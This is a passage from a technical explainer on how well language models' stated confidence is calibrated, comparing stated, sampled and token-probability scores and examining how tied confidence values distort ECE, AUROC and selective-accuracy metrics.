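- For several guesses, it wrote two or four guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counted as the answer.
- For the phrase, it wrote a guess and picked an expression from a fixed list that ran from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

In some versions, the model gave its guess first and its numerical confidence in a second turn, with or without step-by-step reasoning before the guess.

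### Better calibration, similar ranking

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo. "Area" is the selective accuracy area, for which higher is better.

| Score | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA area | SciQ area | TruthfulQA area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, 10 samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| Self-check ("True") | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
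| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 | 0.894 | 0.766 | 0.485 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
| One guess, number in second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
| Same, with reasoning first | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 | 0.830 | 0.683 | 0.551 |
| Phrase, survey value | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |
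| Phrase, measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.492 |

Asking for a single confidence number halved the ECE on TriviaQA but lowered it only from 0.256 to 0.234 on SciQ. That difference of 0.022 is weak evidence of an improvement, because with 1,000 questions the model's accuracy alone has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE on SciQ much more, to 0.065.

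Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for four guesses may also lower confidence because their probabilities have to add up to one, so a model that follows this rule can give its top guess 0.95 only if it leaves 0.05 for the other three. Either way, the request seems mainly to have lowered the stated confidence. The area on SciQ rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, and rescaling the one-guess numbers with a single fitted parameter also brought their ECE down to 0.084.

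The other four models, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, fit this reading. Over the five models and three tests, stated confidence with four guesses had a lower ECE than sampled answer probability in 14 of 15 comparisons, but a larger area in only 8 of 15, about what chance would give. With one guess, both Claude models' stated confidence was worse calibrated on SciQ than the answer probability Tian and colleagues got by sampling.

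TruthfulQA is the exception for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since the area rose from 0.418 to 0.545 when the model stated its confidence as a single number. The test covers common misconceptions, and sampling can't expose a misconception that the model has learned and repeats in all ten samples. The model used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two tests, so its stated confidence reflected some doubt that its repeated answers didn't show.

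### Turning "likely" into a number

Tian and colleagues had to give each phrase a number before they could compute its ECE, and they tried two ways. The first used a social media survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, described in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. The median answer for "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75%.

The second way measures how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, regardless of what people think the phrase means. Tian and colleagues split the questions into five parts, computed the model's accuracy for each phrase on four of them, and tested those values on the fifth. Phrases that did not appear in those four parts kept their survey values.

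Using measured accuracy instead of the survey's numbers made little difference to the ECE on TriviaQA (0.058 compared with 0.062), but lowered it from 0.166 to 0.064 on SciQ and from 0.306 to 0.125 on TruthfulQA. Because the survey assigns each phrase the same number on every test, these differences suggest that the accuracy of the answers GPT-3.5-Turbo gave with the same phrase changed from test to test. If so, someone who learned from trivia questions how often its "likely" answers are correct would be misled on questions about misconceptions. The measured values may not apply to other tests either, because each set came from the test on which it was used.

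Using measured numbers for the phrases did not improve the ranking, and the area under the curve fell slightly on all three tests. The order in which people place the phrases was already good enough. New numbers can change the ranking only by merging phrases or reordering them, and with few examples of a rare phrase, some of that reordering will be noise.

Larger samples of readers show more clearly how vague the phrases are. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* used an online quiz to collect numbers for 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people. The right-hand columns of the table use seanthimons's (2026) summary of those data in *Tidy Tuesday*.

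| Phrase | Median, 123 people | Middle half | Median, 5,174 people | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 75–90% | 80% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% | 75% | 60–85% |

The medians agree well, so the small survey was a decent source of averages. Individual readers differ much more. One in ten put "likely" at 60% or below, and the middle 80% of readers put "realistic possibility", which was not on Tian and colleagues' list, anywhere from 25% to 80%. Publishing a dictionary of such phrases may not help much. Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed fixed ranges for them in 1964, but 23 NATO officers who knew his scale did not follow it when researchers later asked for their own numbers, according to the University of Illinois.

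A reader who sees "likely" therefore learns that the answer is probably right and that the model would have used a stronger phrase if it were more confident, but not how often the model's "likely" answers are right.

### How people read a model's uncertainty

People respond sensibly to such phrases when a model uses them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants saw only text, while the researchers also had a score from the model's token probabilities. For GPT-3.5, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a sister model of GPT-3.5-Turbo that did supply token probabilities.

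When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance. For GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.589, compared with 0.751 for the model's own confidence score, and results for the other two models were similar. Participants' calibration errors were also much larger than those of the models' scores. On multiple-choice questions, where participants judged answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, this was mostly because they trusted the answers too much.

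In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Each step up in the wording raised participants' confidence. Longer explanations also raised it, even with the same phrase, but didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

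The prompt specified which phrase the model used in this experiment, so the results don't show whether models pick their phrases well. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a better choice by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's score, with "not sure" for low scores and "sure" for high ones. Participants' calibration and ranking both improved for all three models. Three vague phrases were enough for this improvement, provided that they were chosen using a good score.

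### Round numbers between 80% and 100%

Asking a model for a number instead of a phrase removes ambiguity, but the reported confidence is still coarse. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models for an answer and a percentage on eight tests of arithmetic, common sense, law, ethics and similar subjects. Most of the percentages fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Xiong, Hu and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. In the survey of 123 people, 86% of the numbers ended in 0 or 5, and Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that one in five quiz participants rounded every estimate.

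GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated percentages were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.377, and did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.551. On a test of sports knowledge, the AUROC was 0.432, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 did better, with an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627.

Because the stated percentages stay high even when answers are wrong, a model's ECE can improve without its confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason step by step on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, its ECE fell from 0.660 to 0.101 because reasoning raised its accuracy close to the high confidence it was already stating. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.650 to 0.548. GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE was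 only 0.064 even though its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo for a list of guesses with probabilities helped here as well. Across five of the eight tests, this method gave an average ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.413 and 0.561 for the plain request. The AUROC gain is larger than the changes in area that Tian and colleagues found on TriviaQA and SciQ. Agreement among five step-by-step samples ranked answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.730.

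### Why an "AUC" of 0.88 can sit beside an AUROC near 0.5

Tian and colleagues report an "AUC" of 0.879 on TriviaQA for the confidence GPT-3.5-Turbo stated with a single guess, and 0.937 for GPT-4. These figures look hard to reconcile with the results of Xiong and colleagues and with those of *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026), which measured stated confidence on TriviaQA itself and found an AUROC of 0.552 for GPT-4 and 0.543 for GPT-4o.

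Most of the apparent conflict comes from the name. Tian and colleagues' "AUC" is the selective accuracy area, which starts from the model's accuracy and not from 0.5. If a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, a useless score gives an area of $a$, because every subset of its answers is then equally accurate on average. A perfect score keeps all the correct answers before the first wrong one, which gives

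$$\int_0^a 1\,dc + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

At 85% accuracy, the area therefore ranges from 0.85 for a useless score to 0.99 for a perfect one. At 35% accuracy, it ranges from 0.35 to 0.72.

Suppose a model uses only two confidence values and gives the higher one to 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.60 at any accuracy, but the area under its accuracy-coverage curve is 0.877 if it gets 85% of the questions right and 0.402 if it gets 35% right. GPT-3.5-Turbo's area on TriviaQA is almost exactly 0.877, which a model can therefore reach even if its confidence only weakly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

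It doesn't prove that the ranking was weak, though. Tian and colleagues' tables don't include accuracy, but it can be roughly estimated from their Brier scores. After rescaling, the one-guess numbers had a Brier score of 0.138 on TriviaQA. If the model had been right 85% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.85 would have scored 0.128, which is better. Its accuracy was therefore probably closer to 80%, and at that accuracy an area of 0.879 requires an AUROC of roughly 0.7. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated confidence may have been a usable guide on trivia and close to useless on Xiong and colleagues' reasoning and law questions. Abbasli and colleagues also had the models reason before stating a confidence, so their lower figures may be partly due to the prompt.

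### Stated confidence against token scores

Tian and colleagues had no token scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so their results don't show that its stated confidence beats token scores. They compared stated confidence with a sampled score, which is easy to mistake for a token score because they called it the model's conditional probability and labeled it "log probabilities" in a figure. The two scores also applied to different answers. The sampled score was for the most common of ten replies, and the stated confidence was for a single guess.

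In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the three tests from Tian and colleagues plus part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, for a total of 20 combinations of model and test. Each model wrote one guess and one probability in reply to Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when they computed its token score.

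When that text was just the question and the word "Answer:", the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568. When it was the prompt that had produced the guess, the average was 0.757. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both cases because the same stated numbers were reused. On average, stated confidence therefore ranked the same models' answers much better than the token score did with the bare question, but worse than it did with the original prompt. The original prompt improved the token score's ranking in all 20 combinations, and the change also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

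Kim and Kang traced most of the change to the instructions in the prompt. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the token score's AUROC to about 0.72, even though this prompt didn't mention confidence. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so "Paris" alone gets a low probability however well the model knows the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. An instruction to be brief removes much of this uncertainty about wording, so the remaining uncertainty is more about the answer.

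This change barely affects ECE. The token score's average ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, even though the score was usually too low in the first case and always too high in the second. For these small open models, stated confidence was worse calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.433, and it ranked answers better than the token score only when the token score came from a prompt other than the one that produced the answer.

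Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a similar result with nine models, including GPT-4o. They computed the token score from the prompt that produced the answer, and its average AUROC was 0.729, against 0.629 for stated confidence. These results don't overturn what Tian and colleagues measured, because customers of GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't get a token score in June 2023. But they are a reason to use token scores where a service still supplies them, and to compute them from the prompt that generated the answer.

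### How the request changes the number

The wording of a request also affects stated confidence. When Tian and colleagues moved the question about confidence to a second turn, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ECE on TriviaQA nearly doubled. Xia and colleagues tested this directly by holding each answer fixed and asking for confidence in seven ways: on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10, with the words "confidence" or "certainty" in place of "probability", and with 13 phrases, either as a plain list or as lettered options. They converted the phrases to numbers using the survey of 123 people, which gives "likely" and "probably" the same value of 0.70.

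GPT-4o correctly named Kiki as the frog in an old children's television series, but its confidence in that answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 over the seven requests, with five of the values between 0.70 and 0.90. This case is extreme, since GPT-4o's standard deviation averaged about 0.055. The average for the smallest model, OLMo-7B, was 0.25, only slightly below the 0.27 for random numbers.

Xia and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is the most prompt-sensitive of the five methods they compared. The comparison isn't quite even, because they reworded the request for confidence when testing stated confidence and the request for an answer when testing the other four methods. When they reworded only the request for an answer, the average standard deviation of stated confidence was 0.03, lower than the 0.08 for the token score. So an operator who keeps to one wording of the confidence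 request avoids most of the problem. Thresholds and recalibration maps fitted with another wording may no longer apply.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, a 2025 comparison of models with people, found that models state higher confidence when told to act as an expert and lower confidence when told to act as a novice, though their accuracy changes little.

Kim and Kang also tested how stated confidence depends on the answer itself. They replaced the model's guess with answers they had chosen and let the model write only the probability. A correct answer got 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the more standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average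 difference between right and wrong answers. Confidence fell to 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. Stated confidence seems to depend largely on whether an answer looks like the right kind of thing, and much less on whether it is true.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Newer models still state too much confidence on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and registered their main analyses in advance. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on harder questions, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier questions, from SciQ and the reading part of the SAT, a college admission test,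 all but the smallest model were underconfident. GPT-3.5-Turbo had been poorly calibrated on SciQ in 2023, but it had to write its own answers, while the newer models chose from four options.

Different tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which they could vary difficulty alone. In LifeEval, a model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. If $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, for a person who has reached age $a$, is right with probability

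$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1 - q_j)$$

where the product is the chance of surviving from $a$ to $i$. No single death has to decide whether the model was right, so the score has none of the usual noise from right-or-wrong labels.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. If stated confidence changed linearly with the true probability between these two points, the two would match at about 66%. Stated confidence would be too high for harder questions and too low for easier ones.

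Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It can occur simply because confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, without any vanity or wish to please. A model's overconfidence on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its overconfidence on another. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives figures for 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. For every model, stated confidence minus accuracy was higher on the hard set. This gap rose from 0.108 to 0.372 for the GPT model, and from −0.025 (slight underconfidence) to 0.196 for the Claude model.

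On LifeEval, the stated confidence of models that reason before they answer had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for ordinary chat models. For Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its stated confidence hardly changed with the margin. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, which could make the reasoning models look better than they would on a less familiar problem.

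The reasoning models also gave round numbers less often, on average. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, and four of the six did so every time. Reasoning models averaged 61%, ranging from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on LifeEval was only 0.063, lower than any chat model's, so round numbers can be fairly well calibrated.

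## Eight confidence values on a sentiment test: what ties do to thresholds and metrics

When a model reports only round numbers, its users have few thresholds to choose from, even if the numbers are well calibrated. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured the effect of this limitation. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to label 872 film-review excerpts from the SST-2 test as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave 95 for more than half of its answers.

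They also argue that ties distort the area under the selective accuracy curve, and that researchers should compute it with a step function instead of straight lines. They are right that straight lines make coarse scores look better than they are, but the step function also has a flaw.

### The gap between two thresholds

An operator who rejects Qwen's roughly 205 least confident answers on SST-2 keeps about 667, of which 97.9% are correct. The next threshold rejects about 345 and keeps about 527, of which 98.7% are correct. No threshold falls between these two, so an operator who needs at least 98% accuracy has to reject 39.7% of the answers instead of 23.6%.

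These percentages imply 14 errors among the 667 answers and 7 among the 527. The stricter threshold therefore discards 140 answers, about 133 of them correct, to remove 7 errors. This looks especially wasteful for the 98% target, which the looser threshold would have met with one fewer error. But any target between 97.9% and 98.7% requires the stricter threshold.

The other three tests gave similar results. They covered five-grade sentiment, the topics of Yahoo questions, and the relevance of Amazon products to a search. Qwen used 11 or 12 confidence values on each. Averaged over all four tests, its five most common values covered 92% of its answers without reasoning and 89% with it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 96% and 90%.

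GPT-4 also repeated values, giving 0.9 on half of its answers in one experiment, and newer models still do this. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on exam questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

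Coarse scores can still rank answers well. GPT-5.2 used only 21 values in the same experiment, and its AUROC was 0.88.

Changing the scale doesn't help much. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 9, Qwen gave one of just five values for 99% of its answers. Dai and Wang had more success with a scale from 0 to 20. A measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, adjusted for task difficulty, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with only 21 possible scores, many of the answers in a set of thousands will still be tied.

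### AUROC when a third of the pairs tie

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are correct, and 80% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 are correct.

There are 81 correct and 19 wrong answers, which makes 1,539 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 57 × 16 = 912 pairs, and the two scores tie in 57 × 3 + 24 × 16 = 555. With half credit for ties,

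$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{912 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 555}{1539} = 0.773$$

Without credit for ties, the result would be 0.593, and with full credit it would be 0.953.

Half credit for a tie is what an operator would get on average by breaking the tie with a coin flip. It also corresponds to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath, which is the AUROC. The curve plots the share of correct answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept as the threshold falls. Keeping a random half of a tied group adds, on average, half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, which is halfway along the straight line to the next threshold's point. The straight lines therefore show exactly what an operator would get on average by breaking ties at random.

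Merdjanovska and colleagues state that AUROC uses steps by default, but the paper they cite, Muschelli's *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019), found the opposite. It compared software in R, Python, Stata and SAS, and found that nearly all of it gives ties half credit. In its example, a yes-or-no test gets an AUROC of 0.604 with half credit and 0.364 without, and two Stata commands report different values. *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* shows that the AUROC function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also gives ties half credit, because it joins the points with straight lines.

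Muschelli's opinion is closer to theirs. A yes-or-no test offers only one useful threshold, and a straight line falsely suggests that others exist, so Muschelli sees merit in drawing steps. But if ties get no credit, a constant score gets an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5, as if it ranked every wrong answer above every correct one.

### Three accuracies at the same coverage

The choice matters more for selective accuracy. Suppose the operator in the 100-answer example wants to keep 80 answers. One threshold keeps 60 answers at 95% accuracy, and the other keeps all 100 at 81%. The operator can fill the gap between them in three ways.

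A step function uses the accuracy at the nearest threshold that keeps at least 80 answers. Here that threshold keeps all 100, for an accuracy of 0.81. Random tie-breaking keeps the 60 confident answers and 20 of the other 40. On average 12 of those 20 are correct, so the accuracy is (57 + 12)/80 = 0.8625. Linear interpolation takes the midpoint between the accuracy at 60 answers, 0.95, and the accuracy at 100, 0.81, which gives 0.88.

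| Rule | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Selective accuracy area |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.81 | 0.894 |
| Random tie-breaking | 0.8625 | 0.917 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.88 | 0.937 |

No operator can reach 0.88 with these scores. The straight line is wrong here, though it was right for AUROC, because accuracy is a ratio whose denominator grows as the operator keeps more answers. If the answers above a tied group make up a share $c_0$ of the total and have accuracy $a_0$, and the group itself has accuracy $b$, then keeping a random part of the group gives

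$$\text{acc}(c) = b + \frac{c_0\,(a_0 - b)}{c}$$

at coverage $c$. In the example this is $0.6 + 0.21/c$, a curve that sags below the straight line. It does so whenever the tied answers are less accurate than those ranked above them, as they should be if the score is any good. The same problem affects precision-recall curves, another way to score classifiers, because precision has a changing denominator too. For those curves scikit-learn uses steps and warns that linear interpolation "can be too optimistic".

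Merdjanovska and colleagues are therefore right to reject linear interpolation. Their case for steps is weaker because it assumes that the operator must treat all tied answers alike. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule for a required coverage keeps every answer above a threshold, rejects every answer below it, and keeps those exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. For 80% coverage in the example, that probability is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5.

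The same kind of rule is optimal for an accuracy target. If the operator needs 90% accuracy on average, a fixed threshold can keep only 60 answers. Keeping each tied answer with probability 0.25 raises the number to 70, of which 63 are correct. The straight line gives an estimate of 74, but keeping that many would lower accuracy to about 88%.

Randomizing doesn't help when the operator knows the penalty for each outcome. If the penalty is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for deferring, the operator should defer all 40 of the lower-confidence questions, and the available thresholds are enough.

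Whether to use steps or random tie-breaking depends on the application. A bank that has to apply the same written rule to every customer may be unable to reject one of two equally confident answers at random, in which case the step function describes its options correctly. A team with time to check only 20 of the 100 answers would check 20 of the 40 doubtful ones, even if it had to choose them at random, but under the step function it would check none of them.

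### A free point when everything is rejected

Most of the gap between 0.937 and 0.917 in the table comes from the end of the curve where every answer is rejected. No answers are left there, so the accuracy is zero divided by zero. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) set it to 100% in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. The probabilities from their gene-expression classifiers varied almost continuously, so this choice hardly affected their curves.

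With coarse scores, the invented point at zero coverage can change the area a lot. In the example, the first real point is at 60% coverage, where the accuracy is 0.95. A straight line from an accuracy of 1 at zero coverage to this point adds a triangle with an area of 0.6 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.015, about three quarters of the total overstatement. The step function isn't affected because it uses 0.95 all the way from zero to 60% coverage, so the invented point adds no area.

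Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code behind several earlier papers and found that researchers often computed the area with scikit-learn's *auc*, a general function that joins points with straight lines. The table shows how this choice affects five scores for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four tests.

| Score | Linear area | Stepwise area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 4 samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
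| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Two guesses with numbers | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Mean of 4 stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Agreement falls from first place to last in the switch to steps. Four samples can produce at most four levels of agreement, and when the samples all match on most questions, the first real point on the curve lies far from zero coverage. As a made-up example, suppose that they match on 85% of the questions and that 70% of those answers are correct. A straight line from 100% accuracy at zero coverage to that point adds a triangle with an area of 0.85 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.13, about as much as agreement lost in the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement score also dropped from first to last, out of four.

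A coarser score would have done even better. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its curve has one real point, at full coverage, where the accuracy is $a$. Linear interpolation then gives an area of $(1+a)/2$. Random confidence scores had a stepwise area of 0.652 in the same experiment, so Qwen's average accuracy was about 0.65. A constant score, which carries no information, would therefore have got about 0.826, the highest area in the table.

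Agreement also ranks last by AUROC, which supports its low rank without relying on steps because AUROC gives ties half credit. The order of some other scores is less certain. The token score has a slightly larger stepwise area than the stated number, but its AUROC is clearly lower. Differences in accuracy may explain part of this mismatch, since the two scores came from different prompts. The step function's penalty for ties may explain another part, since a token score avoids it by almost never repeating a value. Areas computed with random tie-breaking would help separate the two explanations, but Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report them.

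### Stepwise scoring rewards noise

Adding random numbers to the confidence values in the 100-answer example breaks the ties. If the numbers are too small to move any 80% answer above a 95% one, the new scores contain no more information about which answers are correct, yet the stepwise area rises from 0.894 to about 0.917. A researcher could therefore improve a method's published result by adding noise to its confidence values.

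Random tie-breaking removes this loophole because it gives the original and noisy scores the same expected area. Merdjanovska and colleagues dismiss it in an appendix, saying it "approximates linear interpolation". In the example, random tie-breaking gives an area of 0.917, roughly midway between the stepwise 0.894 and the linear 0.937. For a constant score, it gives exactly the stepwise result.

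Shuffling the tied answers only once gives a noisy estimate of the area. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that selective accuracy gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking. With 100 answers, an error in first place lowers the area by 0.052, and one in fiftieth place by only 0.007. When the top 60 answers tie, their errors land in random positions among those 60. One shuffle of the example typically gives an area about 0.017 above or below the average, as large as many of the differences between methods. Researchers can avoid this by averaging many shuffles or by integrating the formula for $\text{acc}(c)$.

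Traub and colleagues propose a different area that also makes ties easier to handle. For each coverage, it counts the wrong answers that the operator keeps as a share of all answers, including the rejected ones. It then averages this share over all coverages, so lower is better. Papers call it AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong answers it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

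The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is 0.053 for an accuracy of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.773. The curve plots the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of examples against the fraction of examples accepted. Because the denominator is fixed, accepting a random half of a tied group adds half of that group's errors on average, so straight lines between thresholds are correct. Rejecting every example leaves no accepted errors, so the curve starts at zero and needs no convention for that point.

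Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the exact calculation for ties. If a tied group occupies positions $s$ up to but not including $e$ in a ranking of $n$ answers, counting from zero, every error in the group adds

$$\omega = \frac{2n - s - e}{2n^2}$$

to the area. In the example, each of the 3 errors at 95% confidence adds 0.007 and each of the 16 at 80% adds 0.002, which again comes to 0.053. No shuffling is needed.

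### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to get rid of the ties themselves. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position, and the stated number discards all of them except the two it chose. Their method, which they call verbalization logprobs, uses these probabilities to compute an expected value:

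$$\text{conf} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_i = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_{i+1} = d)$$

Here $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit, and the result is a percentage. Suppose the model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, and writes 9. It then gives the units digit 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 4, so the confidence is 91%. Another answer marked "95" would probably have slightly different digit probabilities and get a different score.

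The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't. The units probabilities apply only after the 9 that the model actually wrote. After an 8, 0 might have been more likely than 5, and if the average units digit there had been 0.5, the exact expected value would be 87 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 89.95. To compute the exact value, the operator would have to run the model again with each possible tens digit. The approximation is reasonable because the average units digit is always between 0 and 9, so the error is at most 9 points times the probability of the tens digits that the model didn't write, or 2.7 points here.

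The formula also assumes that each digit is a separate token, which held for Qwen. It would count the first digit of an answer of 100 as a ten, so anyone using it with a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro would have to handle that answer separately.

Digit weighting removed nearly all the ties. The number of distinct values Qwen gave rose from eight to 630 on SST-2, and from 11 or 12 to between 1,466 and 2,227 on the other three tests. The stepwise area rose from 0.713 for the plain stated number to 0.736, the highest of any score tested, with no extra inference. ECE hardly changed, going from 0.235 to 0.234.

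The increase of 0.023 in area is weak evidence that the digit probabilities contain useful information, because stepwise scoring rewards any method that breaks ties. Random noise produced an increase of the same size in the 100-answer example, though the match is a coincidence. AUROC is a fairer test because it already gives ties half credit. It rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, which suggests a small improvement in ranking.

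The SST-2 thresholds support the same conclusion. With digit weighting, an operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%, which Merdjanovska and colleagues present as a saving of 11.6% of the data. Random rejection beyond the looser of the two original thresholds would have saved at least as much. That threshold rejects about 205 answers, and rejecting 22 of the next 140 at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98% with only 26% rejected. The difference between 26% and 28.1% is about 18 answers, and one or two errors could reverse it. On this test, the benefit came from having a threshold in the right place, and there is no sign that digit weighting helped identify incorrect answers.

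Digit weighting needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Recalibration can't replace it, because it leaves tied answers tied. Merdjanovska and colleagues say they have no remedy for customers who see only text, but one of the scores they tested comes close to being one. Asking Qwen four times and averaging the stated numbers cut the share of answers with one of the five most common values from 92% to 45%. The averaged score had a stepwise area of 0.734, almost the same as digit weighting, and a slightly higher AUROC of 0.678, but it used four times as many tokens.

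## Recalibrating the probabilities a model states

Recalibration needs only a score and some labelled answers, so it still works when a service returns only text. Temperature scaling, the usual first choice for classifiers, divides logits by a fitted number $T$, but such a service returns only the probabilities the model states, not its logits.

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, applied temperature scaling as directly as possible to the probabilities a model states. They gave each model a text and a fixed list of labels, and asked it to write a probability for every label. For one film review, the model wrote 0.99 for positive and 0.01 for negative. These numbers look just like a classifier's output, so it is easy to put them into the wrong formula.

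### Taking logarithms first

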